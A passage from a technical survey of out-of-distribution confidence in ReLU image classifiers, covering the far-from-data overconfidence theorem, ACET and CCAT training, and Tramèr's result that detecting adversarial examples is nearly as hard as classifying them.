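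Underconfidence from modern training does not help with out-of-distribution inputs either. One of the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested was trained with a recent recipe that blends pictures together and softens the labels. It was 80.9% accurate and had an ECE of 41.3%. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a network with this accuracy can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average. Its AUROC was 74.3%, almost the same as the 74.5% of the network trained against Euclidean perturbations of radius 5, which was 25 points less accurate.

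## Adversarial training on noise images, and why distant inputs escape it

Adversarial training can be applied to out-of-distribution inputs by searching near images that belong to no class for the point where the network is most confident, then training the confidence there down towards $1/K$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) did this with noise images in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They also proved that practically every ReLU network becomes confident somewhere far from its data, whatever the training method, which limits what any such training can achieve.

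### Confidence along a ray

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and average or max pooling. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it away from the origin along the ray through $x$. For almost every $x$, the network's confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The earlier linear classifier, with weights $(2,-1)$, shows this effect. Moving ten times further out, from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(10, 5)$, raises its margin from 1.5 to 15 and its confidence from 0.82 to 0.9999997. The margin grows because the function is linear, even though there is no evidence about the region around $(10, 5)$.

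A ReLU network is a patchwork of linear pieces, and far enough out a ray stays on one of them. The proof runs as follows:

1. Each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a chain of linear maps and shifts, so its logits have the form $f(z) = Vz + a$.
2. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.
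3. A ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it. It therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever.
4. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Each logit is now a straight line in $\alpha$, with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$.
5. The class $k^*$ with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

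The softmax confidence in that class is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} \exp\bigl(-\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)}$$

Every exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem's only condition is that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. If the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between their logits would stay constant, and they would share the probability however far out the input lay. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network, and they leave open how one could enforce them. The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two different rows give the same slope, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of these.

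Confidence may not rise steadily as inputs move away from the data. For example, a small ReLU network can produce a margin of $2\alpha - 3\max(0,\alpha-1)$ between two classes along some ray. At $\alpha=1$ the margin is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At $\alpha=3$ the margin is zero and the confidence is 0.5, the minimum for two classes. At $\alpha=10$ the margin is −7, and the network is 99.9% confident in the other class. A test at moderate distances could therefore suggest that a network becomes less confident away from its data, even though its confidence rises again further out.

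The proof depends only on the architecture, so it holds for any weights that meet the condition, including those from standard adversarial training or outlier exposure.

### Remedies applied after training

Temperature scaling divides the slopes by its constant $T$ but leaves their order unchanged, so the confidence still tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows, but $\alpha$ must be $T$ times larger. With $T=10$, the linear classifier's margin at $(10,5)$ falls from 15 to 1.5, but at $(100,50)$ it is 15 again.

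Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) measured this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* by multiplying uniform noise images by 2,000 and giving them to a CIFAR-10 network. Mean confidence was 98.7% before temperature scaling and 98.4% after. The AUROC was about 10% in both cases, so the network was usually more confident about the noise than about real photographs. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would have accepted most of this noise.

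Other measures of uncertainty have a similar problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, the common measures approach a fixed value as a single feature grows without limit. These measures include entropy, the variance between the members of an ensemble, and mutual information, which measures how far the members disagree beyond their individual uncertainty. An ensemble's confidence may approach a value below 1. For example, if four of five networks become certain of one class and the fifth of another, the averaged confidence tends to 0.8. But it then stays near 0.8 at any greater distance, and nothing in the training ensures that the members disagree at all. Letting one feature grow is also more realistic than brightening a picture without limit, because a single entry in the wrong unit in a table of patient data can put a feature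 far outside its usual range.

Kristiadi and colleagues found a remedy that does change the limit, at least for two classes. They replace the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. The spread of the logit then also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With mean logit $m$ and variance $s^2$, the averaged prediction is approximately the logistic function of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

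If the mean is $1.5\alpha$ and the standard deviation is $2\alpha$, confidence is 0.72 at $\alpha=1$ and never exceeds 0.77. Applying this to the last layer alone is enough for the two-class proof. For ten classes, the evidence is only experimental, and it is mixed. Mean confidence on the scaled noise fell to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 99.9% for an MNIST network.

### A classifier without the problem

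Overconfidence far from the data is not inevitable for classifiers in general. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the $N$ training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero. All logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each class about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl}-w_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. Every class probability lies within $\eta$ of $1/K$ if

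$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\eta)}$$

For ten classes with $\gamma=1$, $A=20$ and $\eta=0.01$, a distance of 2.31 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

They called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) provided one by adding density models to a ReLU classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee for networks with a specially designed extra class. Both methods change the architecture, as the theorem requires.

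### Newer architectures and realistic shifts

Many networks since 2018 use components that the theorem does not cover, such as GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers that behaves like ReLU for large positive and negative inputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 of them grew without bound in both directions. Logits are also unbounded outputs, so smoothness alone probably does not prevent the problem, though an experiment with one input variable is weak evidence about image classifiers.

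Layer normalisation matters more because it rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread, separately for each input. If the activations grow tenfold for a distant input, the layer divides them by about ten. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on a squared-error loss. In experiments with ordinary small networks, the outputs levelled off with a layer norm and grew linearly without one.

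But bounded logits can still give high confidence. With ten classes, if one logit exceeds each of the others by 10, the confidence is 0.9996. Layer normalisation therefore invalidates the proof that confidence must tend to 1, but it does not make confidence low.

There is also evidence that realistic shifts often have the opposite effect. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, and that this constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that guess is a probability of 0.1 for each class. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and limit their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation.

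The ReLU theorem is compatible with this drift because it describes what eventually happens along a ray, which implies little about any particular set of photographs. Valid pictures never reach the limit, and a network's output on them depends on its training.

### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that use noise as outliers. The simpler one is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It adds noise images $Z$ to the training data and penalises the network's log-confidence on them:

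$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Bigl[\log \max_k p_k(Z)\Bigr]$$

This method is nearly the same as outlier exposure, which appeared at about the same time, but it uses noise instead of web photographs. Its penalty also depends only on the largest probability, whereas outlier exposure averages over all classes. Augustin and colleagues consider this second difference minor.

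Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) adds the inner maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\log \max_k p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

For each noise image, PGD searches within the radius for the point $u$ where the model is most confident, and the update lowers the confidence at that point. The loss uses the labelled photographs without perturbation.

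CEDA would need a vast number of samples to cover noise that varies in thousands of dimensions. ACET searches between the samples for points where the network is still confident.

Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half from uniform noise. They then blurred each image with a Gaussian filter whose width varied between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels, which gave the noise some of the smooth, large-scale structure of photographs. Blurring lowers contrast, so they stretched the values to fill the range from 0 to 1. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which made half of every batch noise.

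The radius was 0.3 in the max-norm, or about 76 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is more than nine times the usual limit of 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10. A change that large could alter what a photograph shows, so the original label might no longer apply. This problem does not arise with noise images because they have no original label, and the perturbed ones still looked nothing like the training pictures.

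The training search took 40 steps of size 0.0075, just enough to move a value by the full 0.3. The test search took 200 steps of the same size, so that a network could not pass merely by resisting the shorter search used in training.

### What transferred on CIFAR-10

Hein and colleagues trained the same residual network in three ways: plainly, with CEDA and with ACET. All three used weight decay, which by itself reduces overconfidence, so the plain network was a fairly strong baseline. In the table, the adversarial noise comes from the 200-step search around noise images, and the attacked photographs come from the CIFAR-10 test set. The first three numeric columns give mean maximal confidence (MMC), which should be 0.1 on foreign images.

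| Test images | MMC, plain | MMC, CEDA | MMC, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
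| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

Training with the inner maximum kept confidence low on adversarial noise. CEDA, which trains without it, reached the ideal confidence of 0.100 on sampled noise, but the search found a point with confidence near 1 close to almost every noise image. With ACET, which includes the inner maximum, the much longer test search raised mean confidence only to 0.112.

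This did not reduce accuracy. The test error was 8.87% for the plain network, 8.87% for CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. ACET probably avoids the loss of accuracy that standard adversarial training causes because it never trains the network to keep its answer constant around a photograph.

Most of the improvement on house numbers came without the worst-case search. CEDA, which doesn't use the search, lowered mean confidence from 0.800 to 0.327, and ACET, which does, lowered it to 0.263. Neither method changed confidence much on the three sets of natural photographs. A network can apparently learn to recognise blurred noise from features that no photograph shares, so its confidence on unfamiliar photographs barely changes.

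The choice of outliers seems to explain this more than the training method does. Outlier exposure, which uses web photographs and no adversarial search, improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100, whereas ACET with noise left it at about 85%. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) later reported much better results for ACET with web photographs as outliers instead of noise.

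### Other training sets

Whether training on noise lowers a network's confidence on photographs depends on the images it was trained on. A house-number classifier was tested on photographs of classrooms, which are clearly unlike its training images. Its mean confidence on them was 0.722 after plain training, 0.364 with CEDA and 0.148 with ACET. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.732, 0.551 and 0.435. ACET's worst-case search lowered this classifier's confidence much further than CEDA's noise alone, which the results for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 would not suggest.

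ACET lowered an MNIST classifier's mean confidence on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.492 to 0.101, almost exactly the target, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. Some of the remaining confidence on letters is reasonable, since a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. Such similarity does not justify the CIFAR-100 classifier's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs, which was 0.560 after plain training and 0.530 after ACET.

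MNIST is also the only dataset on which CEDA, which trains without the search, kept confidence low on adversarial noise. Its mean confidence was 0.102, slightly better than ACET's 0.162.

### Adversarial examples it never trained on

ACET also lowered confidence on attacked photographs, although the training used only noise and unaltered photographs. The attack ran for 80 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale. Mean confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.633 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, from 1.000 to 0.369 for the SVHN classifier, and only from 0.999 to 0.863 for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

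Hein and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because adversarial examples lie close to real photographs, while ACET trains on noise images far from them. They suggest that adversarial examples usually lie slightly off the set of realistic images, which would make them a kind of out-of-distribution input.

The benefit is limited, however. An AUROC of 0.512 on CIFAR-10 means that confidence separates attacked photographs from unaltered ones no better than chance. This still improves on 0.034, where the attacked photographs almost always had the higher confidence. The classifier can also still give an attacked photograph the wrong label, so lower confidence does not make it robust in the usual sense.

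A failed search is also weaker evidence than a successful one. If a network's output is almost flat around an image, PGD has little gradient to follow and may miss a confident point. In the confidence histograms for CIFAR-100, the attack around each noise image either reached 100% confidence or made no progress, which suggests that PGD may have missed some confident points this way.

### A region of a different shape

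Meinke and Hein tested whether ACET's protection extends beyond the neighbourhoods it trains on. They retrained it on unblurred uniform noise with the same radius of 0.3. ACET's training region is a cube, in which every value can change by up to the same amount. They then attacked uniform noise images within large ellipsoids, stretched along the directions in which the training pictures vary most. None of these ellipsoids contained a training or test picture, so high confidence inside them was an error.

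The attack used 500 steps and 50 random restarts on each of 200 noise images. Meinke and Hein counted it as successful if it found a point where the network's confidence was higher than its median confidence on real test images. It succeeded for 64.5% of the noise images on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on SVHN and 96.5% on CIFAR-100, but for none on MNIST. The same networks had a perfect AUROC on unperturbed uniform noise.

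Meinke and Hein attribute the failures to the small overlap between the cubes and the ellipsoids. The networks had learned low confidence in the cubes, but this low confidence did not extend to neighbouring regions that are just as unlike photographs.

### Scaling the noise

The theorem predicts that even an ACET network becomes confident when its input is multiplied by a large enough number. Hein and colleagues checked this on 10,000 uniform noise images. For each image, they searched for the smallest factor $\alpha \ge 1$ at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range from 0 to 1 and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

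| Trained on | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% confident after clipping, plain | Over 95% confident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network reached 99.9% confidence at some factor, as the theorem predicts. ACET raised that factor more than fivefold on CIFAR-10 and less than twofold on SVHN, but did not raise it on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the median factor became so large that the limit has no practical meaning.

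The training could only postpone high confidence because its search covered short distances. A uniform noise image in the CIFAR format is about 32 from the origin in Euclidean distance. Multiplying it by 45.3 moves it by about 1,400, whereas ACET's search could move an image by at most 0.3 × √3072, or 16.6. A larger search radius would extend the region where the training acts, but there would still be inputs outside any finite radius around valid images, and the theorem applies to them.

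ACET looks better on the clipped images. At the plain CIFAR-10 network's median factor of 8.1, clipping turns every value above 0.12 into a 1, which leaves an almost white image with dark specks. These are valid images, and the plain networks were overconfident on nearly all of them. CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison, because ACET left the median factor unchanged, so both networks faced similar images. The plain network was more than 95% confident on 99.8% of its images, and the ACET network on 0.0%.

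The SVHN network still gave more than 95% confidence to half of its clipped images. The reason is unclear, since the CIFAR-10 network had a similar median factor but was overconfident on only 3.4% of its clipped images.

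## Training confidence to fall as the perturbation grows

ACET trains on noise images to lower confidence around them. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced a method of the same name, CCAT, that uses no outliers. CCAT perturbs the labelled training images, as standard adversarial training does, but gives the perturbed images different labels.

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct label with full confidence everywhere within the radius. Stutz and colleagues argue that the network cannot sensibly extend this behavior beyond the radius, because a region of confident "cat" predictions must end before it reaches images of dogs. A uniform prediction makes sense almost anywhere, so if the network learns to lower its confidence a short distance from each image, its confidence may stay low further out.

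### A different search and a sliding label

The usual search looks for the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the correct class. Against a classifier that refuses to answer when its confidence is low, this is a poor attack, because it may end at a point where the probabilities are spread evenly. CCAT therefore searches for the point where the network is most confident in a wrong class:

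$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

The training label for $x+\delta^*$ is a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution. With $K$ classes, the target probability of class $k$ is

$$\tilde y_k = \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta^*\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

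Stutz and colleagues set the exponent $\rho$ to 10, which makes the target fall steeply. For ten classes it works out as follows:

| Size of perturbation, as a share of the radius | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

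The radius for CIFAR-10 was 0.03, or 7.65 steps on the 0–255 scale. At a tenth of that radius, the target has dropped to 0.41, although the change is less than one step and therefore too small to store in an ordinary image file. With an exponent of 1, the target would still be 0.55 at half the radius.

Half of each batch is unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels, which trains the network to stay confident on them. The other half is perturbed pictures with mixed labels. Training minimises cross-entropy on both halves.

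This is not strictly a min-max problem, because the two steps optimise different objectives. The search maximises confidence in a wrong class, while the weight update minimises the distance to a target that depends on the perturbation. Danskin's theorem therefore does not cover the procedure, even where the theorem's smoothness conditions hold.

### Two points that are too close together

The one result Stutz and colleagues prove about the method concerns accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points with different labels, exactly $\epsilon$ apart, and 70% of the examples fall on one of them. Each point lies within the other's allowed neighbourhood, so standard adversarial training trains the model towards both labels at both points. The best the model can do is predict the more common class at both, with probability 0.7, which misclassifies 30% of the examples. Training on half unaltered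 and half perturbed examples does not change this.

Under CCAT, a perturbed example that lands on the other point has a uniform label instead of a contradictory one. At the more common point, the correct class gets 0.7 from the unaltered examples and half of 0.3 from the perturbed ones, or 0.85. At the less common point, it gets 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.65. The classifier therefore predicts the correct class at both points, but without full confidence.

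CCAT also lost less accuracy than standard adversarial training in the experiments. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, with no rejection, the error was 8.3% after ordinary training, 10.1% after CCAT and 16.6% after standard adversarial training on the same half-and-half batches. Stutz and colleagues say that CCAT does at least as well as ordinary training when rejection is allowed. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10, because they give CCAT's error with rejection as 6.7% in the main paper but 8.7% in the appendix, compared with 7.4% for ordinary training.

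### Counting errors when the classifier may refuse

CCAT protects against attacks by rejecting any input for which the network's confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. The network is not meant to label attacked images correctly. Without rejection, attacks within the training radius raised its CIFAR-10 error to 96.7%.

Stutz and colleagues chose the confidence threshold $\tau$ using 1,000 held-out images and no adversarial examples, so that at least 99% of the correctly classified images pass. For CCAT, this gave thresholds of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.60 on SVHN and 0.40 on CIFAR-10.

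The usual robust error counts every picture that an attacker can get misclassified. With a threshold, an attack succeeds only if the wrong answer also passes. Writing $f(x)$ for the predicted class and $c(x)$ for the confidence, Stutz and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n \text{ and } c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\bigr]}{\sum_n \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\bigl[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\bigr]}$$

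The perturbation may be zero, so mistakes on unperturbed pictures count too. If 950 of 1,000 pictures have at least one accepted version, and 380 of those have an accepted version that is misclassified, the error is 40%. With $\tau=0$ the formula reduces to the usual robust error.

This measure does not penalise the system for refusing to classify a slightly altered picture that a person would recognise immediately. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering would easily succeed against CCAT, and the measured error would not reflect this.

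### Attacks the training did and did not include

Stutz and colleagues trained small residual networks with only the max-norm attack, then tested them with up to seven attacks for each kind of perturbation. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they kept the most confident adversarial example that any attack found. The table shows robust error after rejection, in per cent, for CCAT and for standard adversarial training (AT) on half-and-half batches.

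| Attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm, training radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for the others) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Max-norm, larger radius (0.4 and 0.06) | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean norm (3 and 2) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Sum of absolute changes (18 and 24) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
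| A few pixels, changed freely (15 and 10) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| A border of 2 or 3 pixels, changed freely | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT's advantage is mainly against attacks not used in training. It did worse than standard adversarial training against the attack used in training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, used a network about ten times as large. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 43.5% against the attack used in training, but 96.9% against an attack that limited the sum of the changes to the input.

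A real attacker would pick whichever method works. When Stutz and colleagues counted an image as an error if any of the attacks not used in training succeeded, CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training had an error above 99% on all three. Leaving out attacks at the larger max-norm radius lowered CCAT's CIFAR-10 error to 77.6%.

Stutz and colleagues chose the exponent partly based on results against these attacks. An exponent of 6 did better on SVHN against the attack used in training, but they kept 10 because it generalised better to the others.

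### Distal examples

The test closest to out-of-distribution confidence starts from uniform noise. PGD then looks for the point near the noise image where the network is most confident, and Stutz and colleagues call the result a distal adversarial example. They report how many of these images pass the threshold, in per cent:

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
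| Standard adversarial, half of each batch | 100.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 |
| Standard adversarial, whole batch | 100.0 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| CCAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CCAT used no noise images in training, so its results on them reflect transfer from adversarial examples to out-of-distribution inputs. Standard adversarial training used the same training images and perturbation radius but showed almost no such transfer.

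The test is easy to pass, though. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the search could change each value by only 0.03, a tenth of the radius of ACET's search, so the images stayed far from any photograph. Stutz and colleagues tested two older detectors that use statistics of a network's internal features. Both also let through few distal examples (at most 2.4% for one and 8.6% for the other) but failed badly against attacked photographs.

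A pass rate of zero is also weak evidence of low confidence, because it means only that confidence stayed below 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and below 0.85 on MNIST, whereas the target for a foreign input is 0.1. A digit classifier could classify noise as a seven with 80% confidence and still have a pass rate of zero. Stutz and colleagues do not report mean confidence on these images, so their results cannot be compared directly with ACET's 0.112.

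They attribute this kind of result to the network treating noise much like the adversarial perturbations it saw in training. Max-norm perturbations look like faint noise, so a network could learn to respond to noisy textures with a uniform prediction. This would lower confidence on noise at any distance from the photographs, but it would do little for a clean photograph of an unknown object, which has no such texture. The tests included no foreign photographs, the inputs on which ACET trained with noise made little difference.

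### Refusing pictures that are still readable

Corrupted pictures keep their labels, so they can be used to measure other effects of the low confidence. On MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, the error on accepted pictures, averaged over the types of corruption, was 5.7% for CCAT and 12.6% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, the errors were 8.5% and 16.2%, respectively.

Much of this improvement comes from rejecting inputs. CCAT rejected 27.9% of the CIFAR-10-C pictures on average, and without rejection it would have been wrong on 27.2%. On MNIST-C it rejected every digit with motion blur, which counts as an error of zero. Those digits are still readable, since the network from standard adversarial training, with no rejection, got only 2.7% of them wrong.

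CCAT was poorly calibrated on sheared (slanted) digits. It predicted the correct label for 98.9% of them but rejected 72.6%. Since it rejects inputs when its confidence is below 0.85, its average confidence on these digits was at most about 0.89, which is at least roughly 10 points below its accuracy. Lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs can therefore make calibration under shift worse.

CCAT's confidence did not always fall when it should have. When a corruption replaced each digit with its outline, CCAT accepted 34.3% of the images, with a confidence of at least 0.85, and misclassified 70.5% of those.

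### How far the low confidence extends

Stutz and colleagues argue informally that low confidence extrapolates to larger perturbations. The target drops so steeply that it is almost uniform by the time the perturbation reaches the full radius, and the loss does not push the network away from the uniform distribution after that. However, the loss also does not constrain the network's predictions beyond the radius. Their proof covers only the two points above, so the evidence for low confidence at larger perturbations is empirical.

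When one MNIST digit was gradually blended into another, CCAT's predictions became nearly uniform for images between the two, while a model trained with standard adversarial training stayed confident and switched class abruptly. On SVHN, CCAT's predictions mostly stayed near uniform along adversarial directions past the radius.

The ReLU theorem covers these residual networks, so a network can produce high confidence even when training does not reward it.

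CCAT is weak on CIFAR-10, where doubling the max-norm radius removed nearly all of its protection. Even within the original radius, attacks found a confident wrong answer for 59.9% of the test pictures, so the network had no consistent low confidence to extrapolate. Letting the threshold reject 5% of correctly classified pictures instead of 1% reduced the error under the type of attack used in training only from 68.4% to 66.0%.

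It is also hard to know whether the attacks found the worst points. On SVHN, a single run of the confidence-maximising attack from the unaltered picture gave these errors (in per cent):

| Steps in the attack | Standard adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38.4 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 46.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 49.9 | 22.8 |
| 2,000 | 50.1 | 23.3 |

CCAT's training used 40 steps, so the network seems to have learned low confidence mainly on the perturbations that a short search finds. Even the best single run was far below the 39.1% that all the attacks reached together, whereas for standard adversarial training one run came within 4 points of the combined result.

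The CIFAR-10 results at the doubled radius are more worrying. The gradient attack produced an error of 72.6% on CCAT, but attacks that use only the network's outputs produced 87.4%. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and the gradient attack did do better on standard adversarial training (92.1% compared with 87.1%). Following the CCAT network's gradients is apparently not a reliable way to find the points where it is confident, so its true error may be higher than any of these figures.

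Stutz and colleagues ran a broad set of attacks, but they were testing their own method. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) uses CCAT as a baseline for a different rejection method and describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. Even the original CIFAR-10 results are too weak to support that description.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

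Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejection is only a slightly easier goal than correct classification, even though it requires only detecting that something is wrong. A classifier with a reject option is robust on a picture at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$. Any such classifier can be used to build an ordinary one, with no reject option, that is robust on the same picture at radius $\epsilon/2$.

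The construction takes a possibly attacked input $\hat x$ and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any input that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a picture $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and so at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

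The search is impractical for a deep network, but it requires no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. We should therefore be as surprised by a claim to detect attacks at radius $\epsilon$ as by a claim to classify correctly at $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean radius of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that radius reached 30%. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the defences. The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, since heavy computation at test time might make classifiers more robust.

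CCAT was not among the 14, but its figures allow the same check. A cautious estimate of a detector's robust accuracy is 100% minus the rates at which it accepts attacks, rejects unaltered pictures and makes ordinary errors. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, this is about 45% at a Euclidean radius of 2, which implies a classifier with 45% robust accuracy at radius 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at radius 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so the claim is believable. Against the attack it was trained on, CCAT's implied accuracy is about 29%, far below the 79% that the best classifier reached at a similar radius.

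The MNIST result looks less reliable. CCAT's near-perfect score at a Euclidean radius of 3 implies that a classifier exists that is almost 99% accurate at 1.5. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, the best adversarially trained classifier without rejection was 91.5% accurate at that radius, and one trained on Euclidean attacks of that size was 84.8% accurate. Either CCAT contains an unrecognised advance in robust classification or the attacks missed some confident errors. Missed errors seem more likely, because CCAT's results depended so much on how long the attacks searched and where they started.

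The reduction applies only to pictures that start from a known class. A distal example has no correct label for a classifier to recover, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that a network can reject noise easily. It does suggest that confidence is harder to control near familiar pictures, where a small change separates an input that should get a confident answer from one that should not.

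## Adversarial training on both familiar images and outliers

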